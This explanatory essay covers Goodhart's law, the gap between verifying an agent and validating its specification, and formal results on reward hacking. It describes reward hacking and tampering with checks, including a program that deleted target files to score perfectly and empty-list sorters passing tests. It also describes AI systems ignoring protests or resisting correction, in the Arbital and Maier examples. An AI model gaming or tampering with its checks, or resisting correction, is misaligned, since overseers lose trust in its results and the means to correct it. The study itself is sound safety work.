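# Goodhart's law and the limits of verification: how a faithfully checked agent can still optimise the wrong objective

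## What checking an agent establishes, and what it leaves open

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people try to raise it. Verification is checking that a system meets a written specification. Both matter when engineers build an agent (a program or trained model that chooses actions or outputs), give it a score to maximise, and then check that it does what the score requires. A successful check shows that the agent meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what the engineers wanted. If the specification is faulty, an agent that optimises it well can serve their purpose worse than a less capable agent would.

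The goal, U, is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy, P, is the measurable quantity that the agent optimises instead. A specification is the written condition or score that people check an agent or its output against, and it is the proxy when the agent is rewarded for meeting it. The verifier is the procedure that decides whether the agent or its output meets the specification, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model.

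Rudner and Toner (2021) make nearly the same distinctions in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, which might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does. A specification error is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and an implementation error is a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

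A proxy can fail even when the system works as built. Rudner and Toner describe an Amazon tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained it on the CVs of past hires, so resemblance to them became the proxy for being a strong candidate. The model reproduced the gender disparity in Amazon's hiring and marked down CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project discovered this only after several months.

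### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark behind the law in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He was discussing monetary targeting, then a new doctrine, under which a central bank tries to steer the economy by holding the money supply to a target. He suggested that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He later called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such regularities can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when economists collected the data. A central bank that acts on such a regularity gives banks and borrowers new reasons to change their behaviour, and the old data do not show how they will change it.

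The American psychologist Donald Campbell may have described the problem before Goodhart. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it should monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. Most observers found this scandalous, but the contractors' reading of the contract is hard to fault.

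The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later still, in *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the audit of British universities. In AI research, Goodhart's law now refers to any case where people or algorithms push a metric so far that further optimisation stops helping or does harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

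### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine present the distinction through a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Verification is concerned with "Am I building the product right?", and validation with "Am I building the right product?" Boehm's formal definitions are narrower. Verification compares the products of each development phase with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation evaluates the finished software for compliance with the software requirements. Taken literally, even validation tests software only against written requirements, so a program could pass both checks and still be useless to the people who ordered it.

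Other authorities define validation more broadly. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines it as checking whether a product will do what the customer intended in the environment where it will be used. The IEEE software standard (2004) likewise distinguishes conformity to requirements from fitness for the intended use. The broader sense is more useful here because it includes the whole question of the goal in validation.

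Let S be the set of outputs that meet the specification, and A the set of outputs that the designers would accept if they fully understood them. Verification establishes that an output is in S, but the designers care whether it is in A. To conclude that it is, they would also need to know that everything in S is in A, which verification does not establish. Outputs in S but not in A are false positives, because the verifier accepts them even though they fail the goal. A better verifier does not remove this kind of false positive. A formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, but both establish only that an output is in S.

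Designers cannot validate a specification by the same method, because they have no complete written goal to compare it with. Any goal they wrote down would be another specification, open to the same doubt. They can, however, look at results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. In one, Marc Schoenauer used such an algorithm to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion in geophysics. The algorithm produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert who examined them declared that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution. They were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which the criterion did not exclude because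 no geologist had ever thought of proposing one.

### A sorting program, checked by hand

Suppose a customer wants a program to sort lists of numbers, but requires in writing only that the output be in ascending order. An output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ meets this requirement if yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1. Given [3, 1, 2], an ordinary sorting program returns [1, 2, 3]. The verifier checks that 1 ≤ 2 and 2 ≤ 3, and accepts the output.

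A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the requirement for [3, 1, 2] and every other input. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be out of order, and the requirement holds vacuously. The proof takes one line. A proof checker would accept it, and a test suite would pass the program.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes variants of a program, counts how many tests each variant passes, and breeds from the high scorers. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

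The tests were reasonable for programs written by people. Lehman and colleagues remark that people write test cases with human coders in mind. Hardly any human coder would submit a sorting program that throws the data away, so ordered output is good evidence that a human-written sort works. It was less reliable evidence for GenProg, which searched among programs of a different kind and selected for the test result itself. Steele describes the same pattern in monetary statistics, with banks in place of the evolutionary search.

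The customer can rule out an empty output for a non-empty input by also requiring that each number occur equally often in both lists. Requiring only that every number in either list appear somewhere in the other would let a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and pass. Together, the ordering and counting requirements allow only one output for each input, because a list of numbers has exactly one ascending arrangement.

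The customer's requirements still don't limit how long the program may take. A program could meet both requirements on every input by going through the possible arrangements of the input, one after another, until it reaches an ascending one. A list of 20 different numbers has 20! arrangements, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and going through them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. No customer would want this program, even though a proof that it sorts correctly would be sound.

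In another GenProg project in the same collection, the experimenters limited the processor time a program could use, to avoid runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues add that in all the GenProg cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours. Such fixes work when someone notices the problem, and an empty list is easy to notice. Rudner and Toner worry more about specification errors that stay invisible in testing and appear only over long periods or at large scale.

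### Wrong specification or unfaithful agent

The agent in the sorting example does not have to misbehave. A faithful agent pursues the proxy it was given, with no hidden aim and without altering the check. Such agents produce much of what researchers call reward hacking, which means gaining a high proxy score in a way that does not serve the goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is difficult, and the agent instead flipped it over, which raised the bottom face just as well. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which had optimised the reward it was given. They also note that a weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution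 that a slight misspecification permits, and so may end up nearer to what the designers intended than a strong one that finds it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly an agent, or the training that made it, selects for high values of the proxy.

An agent can also fail under a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its main example from earlier work, in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changed from episode to episode, and during training the agent could learn it by following an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot even as its reward, which it could observe, fell further below zero. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.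 The reward was correct throughout, since it rewarded only the correct order. But during training, following the expert had led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order, and the agent had learned to follow its partner.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the wrong aim even though its specification is correct. Shah and colleagues apply the term only when the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended task and uses them coherently for a different one. When they flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of capability, not goal misgeneralisation.

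| | Specification matches the goal | Specification differs from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent faithful** | The intended result | Reward hacking through a loophole: the empty list, the flipped block |
| **Agent not faithful** | Goal misgeneralisation: the agent that follows its partner. Also reward hacking by tampering with a sound check | Both faults together; curing one leaves the other |

Tampering is the hardest entry to classify. In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how far a program's output differed from target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave it and all the other programs perfect scores. Krakovna and colleagues discuss tampering as part of specification gaming because the designers had wrongly assumed the agent could not affect the specification. A practical reason to separate it from the flipped block is that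 engineers can deal with tampering by putting the check out of the agent's reach. Guarding the reward function would not have helped with the flipped block, because the arm never touched that function.

Goal misgeneralisation can also be remedied without changing the specification, by training the agent on more varied situations. In Shah and colleagues' small grid world, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect themselves against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had the same reward but also encountered situations without monsters, and they did not make this mistake. More varied inputs would not fix the sorting program, because an empty list passes the check whatever the input.

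Verification can in principle detect an agent that departs from its specification, at least in the situations the check covers. An agent that faithfully follows a wrong specification correctly passes, and a more rigorous check against the same specification only confirms the result.

Alignment researchers, following work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, call the match between specification and goal "outer alignment", and the match between the specification and the aim a trained model has actually acquired "inner alignment". The table's columns correspond to outer alignment and its rows roughly to inner alignment. The fit is rough because Hubinger's account assumes that the model is itself an optimiser with an internal objective. Shah and colleagues drop that assumption and define a goal by behaviour alone, so the model need not represent or desire anything. Tampering with a check is also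 defined by what an agent does to its specification, whatever its aim. On either account, success at inner alignment does not make up for a failure of outer alignment, because a model whose aim more closely matches a faulty specification pursues the fault more reliably.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using an automatic checker. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program, the checker runs on each attempt, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. The specification is then the proxy, and any incorrect answer that passes the checker earns the same reward as a correct one.

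## Conceptual analysis: four ways a proxy separates from its goal

A wrong answer can pass a checker for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these reasons by mechanism. In their basic model, a regulator (anyone who steers a system by a metric) cannot act on the goal directly, so it selects only states of the system in which the metric reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. This selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant arises when the regulator intervenes in the system, and the adversarial variant arises when other agents with their own goals respond to the metric.

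### Regressional Goodhart: selecting for error

When a proxy measures the goal with some error, an item can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Selecting for high scores favours both. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team will probably be better than a random one, but by less than the general trend would suggest.

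In the simplest case the size of this disappointment has an exact formula. Let P = U + error, where the goal value U and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Suppose someone picks an item with proxy score p and wants to know what goal value to expect. Write U = kP + R, where k is a constant and R is whatever kP leaves over. The covariance of R with P is cov(U, P) − k var(P). Because U and the error are independent, cov(U, P) = var(U) and var(P) = var(U) + var(error). Setting k = var(U) / (var(U) + var(error)) therefore makes the covariance zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the score carries no information about R, whose mean is zero. This leaves

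E[U | P = p] = p × var(U) / (var(U) + var(error)).

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so for an item with a proxy score of 4, the expected goal value is 2 and the expected error is 2. The error averages zero over all items, but it averages above zero over items picked for their high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version and conclude that, if this is the only kind of Goodhart effect present, the expected goal value always rises with the proxy score. A score of 8 predicts a goal value of only 4, but that is still better than 2. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimising the measure can be counterproductive when errors are long-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops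 the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

A regulator who knows the variances can correct for the disappointment by multiplying each score by the fraction. When the distributions are normal, this changes the forecast but not the choice, since the ranking stays the same. With other distributions, a correction can change the choice too. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal value with variance 1 and a measurement that adds or subtracts exactly 10, with even odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly comes from a goal value of 1, and a score of −8 from a goal value of 2, so the item with the lower score is almost certainly better. Such corrections often require too much computation, and they are only as good as their assumptions about the error.

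Proving that the agent is faithful does not change the formula, because the error is in the proxy and a faithful agent selects on the proxy. The proof does rule out any further error from the agent, so when regressional error is the only kind present, a more faithful agent does better. Suppose U and the proxy's error each have variance 1, and the agent picks the best of 1,000 candidates. If it ranks them by P alone, the expected goal value of its choice is about 2.3. If a bug adds independent noise of variance 1 to the ranking, the expected value drops to about 1.9.

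### Goodhart's curse

Searching a large space for high scores selects for errors much more strongly. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimiser's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, illustrates it with an agent that has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but the agent will still choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest of the five unreliable estimates averages about $96.

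"Goodhart's curse" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what happens when the estimate is a proxy for the designers' values. An agent that searches widely for high P will tend to find places where P is higher than U. It does not need to look for loopholes, because a place where the designers mistakenly set P too high is a likely place to find a very high score. A more powerful agent searches more possibilities and can find smaller mistakes. In the equal-variance example, the expected error of the chosen item is about 1.1 for the best of 10 candidates and 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

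The expected goal value in that example rises by the same amount, from 1.1 to 2.3. Arbital concedes, crediting Scott Garrabrant, that when the proxy and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high goal value. Goodhart's curse therefore establishes that optimisation selects for errors. Showing that this also does damage requires assumptions about the errors, and the article acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which it does.

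### Extremal Goodhart: leaving the familiar range

In the extremal variant, people learn how proxy and goal are related under ordinary conditions, and optimisation then moves the system to conditions where the relation is different. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that works well enough over the observed range, or it may be exactly right over that range while a different relation holds beyond it. Wind gauges, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than they are designed for, and measured speed is then a poor guide to wind damage.

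Gao and colleagues illustrate the variant with the length of a language model's answers. To take an invented example, suppose an answer of L words has a true value of L − L²/1000, the proxy is P = L, and everyone has so far seen only answers of up to 50 words. At 50 words the true value is 47.5, so the proxy overstates it by only 2.5. The true value peaks at 250 when the answer has 500 words, then falls to zero at 1,000 words and −2,000 at 2,000 words, while the proxy keeps rising. The example has no random error, and the data on short answers show very little of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because the proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation.

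The piles of polyhedral rock from the seismic experiment are also an extremal case, because the criterion had worked on the kinds of layout that geologists propose. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to account for most of the decline they measured when they optimised hard against a learned reward model.

A proof that an agent maximises L would be as valid at 2,000 words as at 50, but the relation between length and value does not carry over from the shorter length to the longer one. No proof about the agent can establish that relation, because it is not a property of the agent.

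### Causal Goodhart: acting on the wrong link

In the causal variant, a regulator acts on a correlation between the proxy and the goal, and the action raises the proxy without raising the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example that umbrellas are correlated with rain, but carrying one will not make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant separate three forms of this variant by where the regulator intervenes.

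The regulator may act on a shared cause. If scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests, a teacher who trains everyone in test-taking weakens the correlation, which makes each score a worse proxy for the other. The regulator may also act on something between the goal and the metric. Suppose a hospital judges its care by the number of written complaints, and patients have to ask for a form to complain. A manager who stops handing out forms brings the number to zero without improving the care. Finally, the regulator may set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

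These failures can occur even when people understand the system. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills may build enough of them to alter the wind, which makes the map inaccurate.

Faithfulness prevents only some of these failures. By definition a faithful agent does not alter the check, so it will not change the grades. It may still drill test-taking skills or withhold the forms, because both raise the proxy it was given. Even the protection against changing grades depends on what the proof covers. An agent that rewrites the record does maximise the recorded score, so a proof of maximisation alone would not rule it out. The designers must also require that the agent leave the record alone, and prove separately that it does.

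### Adversarial Goodhart: other agents respond

The adversarial variant requires at least one other agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator offers that agent an incentive.

When an incentive separates a proxy from its goal, the result is called a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. This could only weaken any existing connection between lines of code and productive work.

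Even without being offered an incentive, an agent can exploit a regulator's metric by pursuing its own aims where the metric is wrong. An advertiser who knows how a search engine ranks pages can advertise on pages that the ranking overrates. Such pages may be a tiny part of the web, but the search engine puts them at the top of its results. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent's aim and the quantity it selects for can be uncorrelated over the system as a whole and become correlated only among the states that the regulator selects.

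A proof of faithfulness helps most against this variant, because it can rule out one possible adversary, the checked agent itself. It has no effect on advertisers, cobra breeders or other programs. Demski and Garrabrant add that adversaries can come from inside a search. If an agent looks for solutions in a space rich enough to contain other agents, some candidates may behave well only during testing. A proof about the agent running the search would then have to extend to whatever the search finds.

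Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rough generalisation, that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a proxy that has held up under moderate optimisation may have been tested only against the earlier variants.

### When verification helps

The most direct argument for verifying an agent with a faulty specification is that it leaves only specification errors, but this assumes engineers can remove every implementation error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective in practice, however well developers specified it. The model cannot represent every possible solution, it learns from a finite sample of situations, and training stops short of the best solution available.

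This casts doubt on how much can be verified. If Maier and colleagues are right, a large trained model doesn't exactly maximise its objective, so nobody will prove that it does. A realistic proof would establish something narrower, such as that the model never takes a certain kind of action.

Fixing implementation errors improves the outcome whenever a higher proxy score still goes with a higher goal value. One example is fixing the bug that added noise to the ranking of 1,000 candidates. Another is the length example when answers are short, where almost any fix that lets the agent write more will help.

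Verification also helps engineers diagnose failures. When an unverified agent produces a bad result, the fault may lie in the specification, the agent or both. Engineers who guess wrongly may change a sound specification to compensate for a bug in the agent. If they have a proof that the agent meets the specification, and the proof's assumptions held, they know to look for the fault in the specification. For the sorting program that returned an empty list, engineers with a proof that it met the tests would have known to examine the tests. The proof helps only once someone recognises the result as bad, which took the engineers of Amazon's recruiting tool months.

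### When verification harms

The case against verification is that imperfect agents do less damage under a faulty specification because they don't pursue it all the way. In the length example, whether fixing a bug helps or hurts depends on the word limit. Suppose the bug stops an agent at 100 words, where the answer is worth 90. Fixing it raises the value to 250 if the system allows at most 500 words, but lowers it to −2,000 if the limit is 2,000 words.

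Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend this idea to very capable agents whose objectives score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. An agent with no information about the world or the designers' wishes is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two agents. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this type causes catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

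Arbital describes another form of slack, which comes from an agent's own uncertainty. Suppose designers tell an AI to pursue human values, which they define by a formula about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the formula recommends, and it treats people's protests as evidence about that. Later it studies a brain in enough detail to be certain that the formula ranks giving people heroin above everything else, and protests no longer make any difference. The formula was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had prevented the worst consequences.

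These arguments concern capability and knowledge, and a proof of faithfulness adds neither. Verification does remove slack when it leads engineers to fix an error that was holding the agent back, or when a successful proof persuades them to give the agent more time, computing power or authority. Accidental slack is also an unreliable safeguard, because a bug can push an agent towards a harmful action as easily as away from one.

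Designers who want slack can write it into the specification, where a proof would preserve it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one such design, the quantiliser, proposed by Taylor in 2015. The designers supply a distribution of actions whose average error they trust to be at most c. The quantiliser then draws at random from the top-scoring fraction f of that distribution, rather than taking the action with the highest score. Its expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error falls in that top fraction. With c = 0.01, drawing from the top tenth gives a bound of 0.1, and drawing from the top hundredth gives a bound of 1. The designers still have to find a trustworthy distribution and estimate c, and they will always have a reason to make f a little smaller, because doing so selects higher-scoring actions.

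The harm is also limited when the verifier stays close to the truth. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) considers a reward whose size never exceeds C, and a verifier whose distribution of outcomes is within ε of the true one in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The expected true reward is then at most C√(2ε) below the expected reward according to the verifier. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall cannot exceed 0.2. Once ε reaches 2, the bound is as large as the reward's whole range and guarantees nothing. But the verifier has to stay accurate on the outcomes the agent produces after optimisation, and in the extremal variant it does not.

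The other argument for harm is that a proof can make people overconfident. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a similar mistake in decision theory. An AI whose preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice behaves as if it maximised some utility function, but Neth argues that this should not reassure anyone about its safety, because the function could be anything. A proof that an agent follows a wrong specification should be no more reassuring. It does harm if people stop examining results because of it, since they may then not notice that the proxy is failing, but it does no harm of this kind if they treat it only as evidence about the implementation. Conceptual analysis cannot settle which response is more common, because that depends on how engineers and managers behave.

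### What the argument assumes about values

Neth accepts that proxies can be useful when the real values are too complicated to measure, and asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Talk of a goal that a proxy stands for may seem to assume that everything people care about reduces to a single number, but Neth does not reject proxies on those grounds.

The paper uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the goal depends on every feature of the world and the proxy depends on only some. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. In Neth's example the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the goal is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the proxy is happiness alone, maximising it reduces beauty to zero and leaves happiness, and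 therefore the goal value, at about 4.25. The goal value falls from 6 if the world started with 3 of each feature, but rises slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. The rise is possible because the agent cannot reduce beauty below zero.

Neth calls the condition that separates these cases Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every attainable world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, holds when, in every best attainable world, some omitted feature is above its minimum. It implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, though the result may still be better than the present. Stating Actual Balance requires only a ranking of worlds from worse to better, possibly an incomplete one, so someone who doubts that value has a numerical scale can still accept that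 proxies fail. The regression formula does require such a scale, because variances make no sense without one.

Another objection is that the model makes failure too easy by letting the optimiser trade one feature for another without restriction until resources run out. In practice, many things people value are hard to change separately, and a moderately able agent that pursues one may improve others too. Neth agrees that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on the world staying that way. The results also concern only the long run. They don't establish how soon a proxy will begin to fail, and it could do good for a long time before then.

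### Whether every proxy fails catastrophically

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate the most extreme claim in this area, the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". This is the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a formal model would need to contain to test it, and conclude that the necessary conditions may make such a model exceedingly hard to analyse. Simple models leave out the danger. For example, no position on a chessboard represents human extinction, so no objective for a chess program can lead to it within the model. The difficulty of modelling the danger weakens one reason for scepticism, the absence of a mathematical proof that AI is dangerous, but it also leaves those who believe the law without a proof.

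The normal case from the start of this section is a counterexample to the claim that every imperfect proxy fails, because optimising the proxy without limit also raises the expected goal value without limit. Defenders of the law can reply that the word "virtually" allows for exceptions, and that errors in real specifications are unlikely to be so well behaved. Maier and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can tell in advance whether a given discrepancy is harmless or disastrous, or how far the proxy can be optimised before it fails, and that developers should therefore limit the optimisation of general-purpose AI. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a proxy will fail, since the breaking point may lie beyond any level of optimisation the agent can reach.

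*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, notes that a person can accept that optimising an imperfect goal "sufficiently hard" would be fatal and still doubt that any real system will optimise that hard. Much of the disagreement about risk is then about capabilities, and agreeing on Goodhart's law would not resolve it.

Researchers also disagree about whether people could stop in time. Neth considers a policy of "chill optimisation", in which people begin with the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. Maier and colleagues expect that a capable enough system would resist correction before its developers could act, making the loss of control irreversible. Neth recognises this problem and adds that the effects of a bad proxy may be delayed or hard to tell apart from other causes. Neth still suggests that ensuring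 an AI lets people switch it off is arguably more tractable than constructing the right proxy for every situation. If so, it may also be a better target for verification, because designers would have to specify only how the agent responds to being switched off, rather than everything they value.

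## Theorems on optimising the wrong objective

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants explain how a proxy can fail, but not whether a particular proxy will fail or how much harm it will do. Several theorems address these questions, each under its own assumptions. Without those assumptions, the theorems seem to contradict one another, since one implies that almost every proxy can mislead and another that optimising a flawed proxy harder keeps improving the result.

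Some of these theorems use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, and its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A policy's true return is calculated using a reward function that captures the goal, and its proxy return using the reward function the agent receives.

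### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the strictest standard. They ask for a proxy such that no change of policy that raises the proxy return ever lowers the true return. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

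where J₁ is the return under one reward function and J₂ the return under the other. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that differ in true return, but it never ranks them the wrong way round.

Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least as many rooms. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable. A reward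 of 1 for every room is unhackable when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. It is hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These results assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, one possible policy is to clean the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise do nothing. Under the reward for attic and bedroom, this policy has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy was unhackable for fixed plans, but it now ranks the random policy above cleaning only the kitchen, which has the higher true return.

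Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, in only two cases. The first is that one of the functions gives every policy the same return, which leaves the agent nothing to optimise if that function is the proxy. The second is that both functions rank all policies identically, which makes the proxy as good as the goal itself.

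The proof starts by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is linear in the counts. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any way, the visit counts of its policies fill a solid region, and from any point inside that region the agent can take a small step in any direction. Each non-constant reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Its return rises along any step at less than a right angle to that direction and falls along any step at more than a right angle. When two reward functions have different directions, some step makes less than a right angle with one and more than a right angle with the other, so it raises one return and lowers the other.

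For any true reward function and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward until any further change would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. The two policies tie at that point, and the reward function there is the proxy. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a solid region.

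Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to come across it, so a hackable proxy may never mislead an agent in practice. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it.

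*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition of unhackability to just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Unhackability then means that the optimised policy cannot have a higher proxy return than the reference policy but a lower true return. This is much weaker than a guarantee over all policies, but it may be all a designer needs.

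### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Neth's example of happiness and beauty borrows a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In this model, the goal and the proxy each increase continuously with the attributes they include, every attribute uses up shared resources, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy to, or arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

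In Neth's example, beauty ended at zero. Every attribute omitted from the proxy likewise ends at its minimum if the world settles into a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

This may do little harm if the floors are tolerable. A further theorem shows that the damage has no limit when, for every level u, the feasible states with a goal value of at least u form a compact set, here meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually pushes the goal value below any given u, provided the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the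 feasible states with a goal value of at least u, which exists because the set is compact. From there the agent can still lower an omitted attribute and raise an included one. So some states have a higher proxy value than any state worth u or more, and the agent will end up among them.

In an invented example, an online platform has two attributes, advertising revenue, a, and user well-being, w. The goal is to maximise a + w, but the proxy is a alone. Limited resources require that 2ᵃ + 2ʷ ≤ 64. The platform starts with a = 2 and always uses all its resources.

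| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | Goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 5.91 | 7.91 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 5.81 | 3.00 | 8.81 |
| 5.98 | 0.00 | 5.98 |
| 6.00 | −10.00 | −4.00 |

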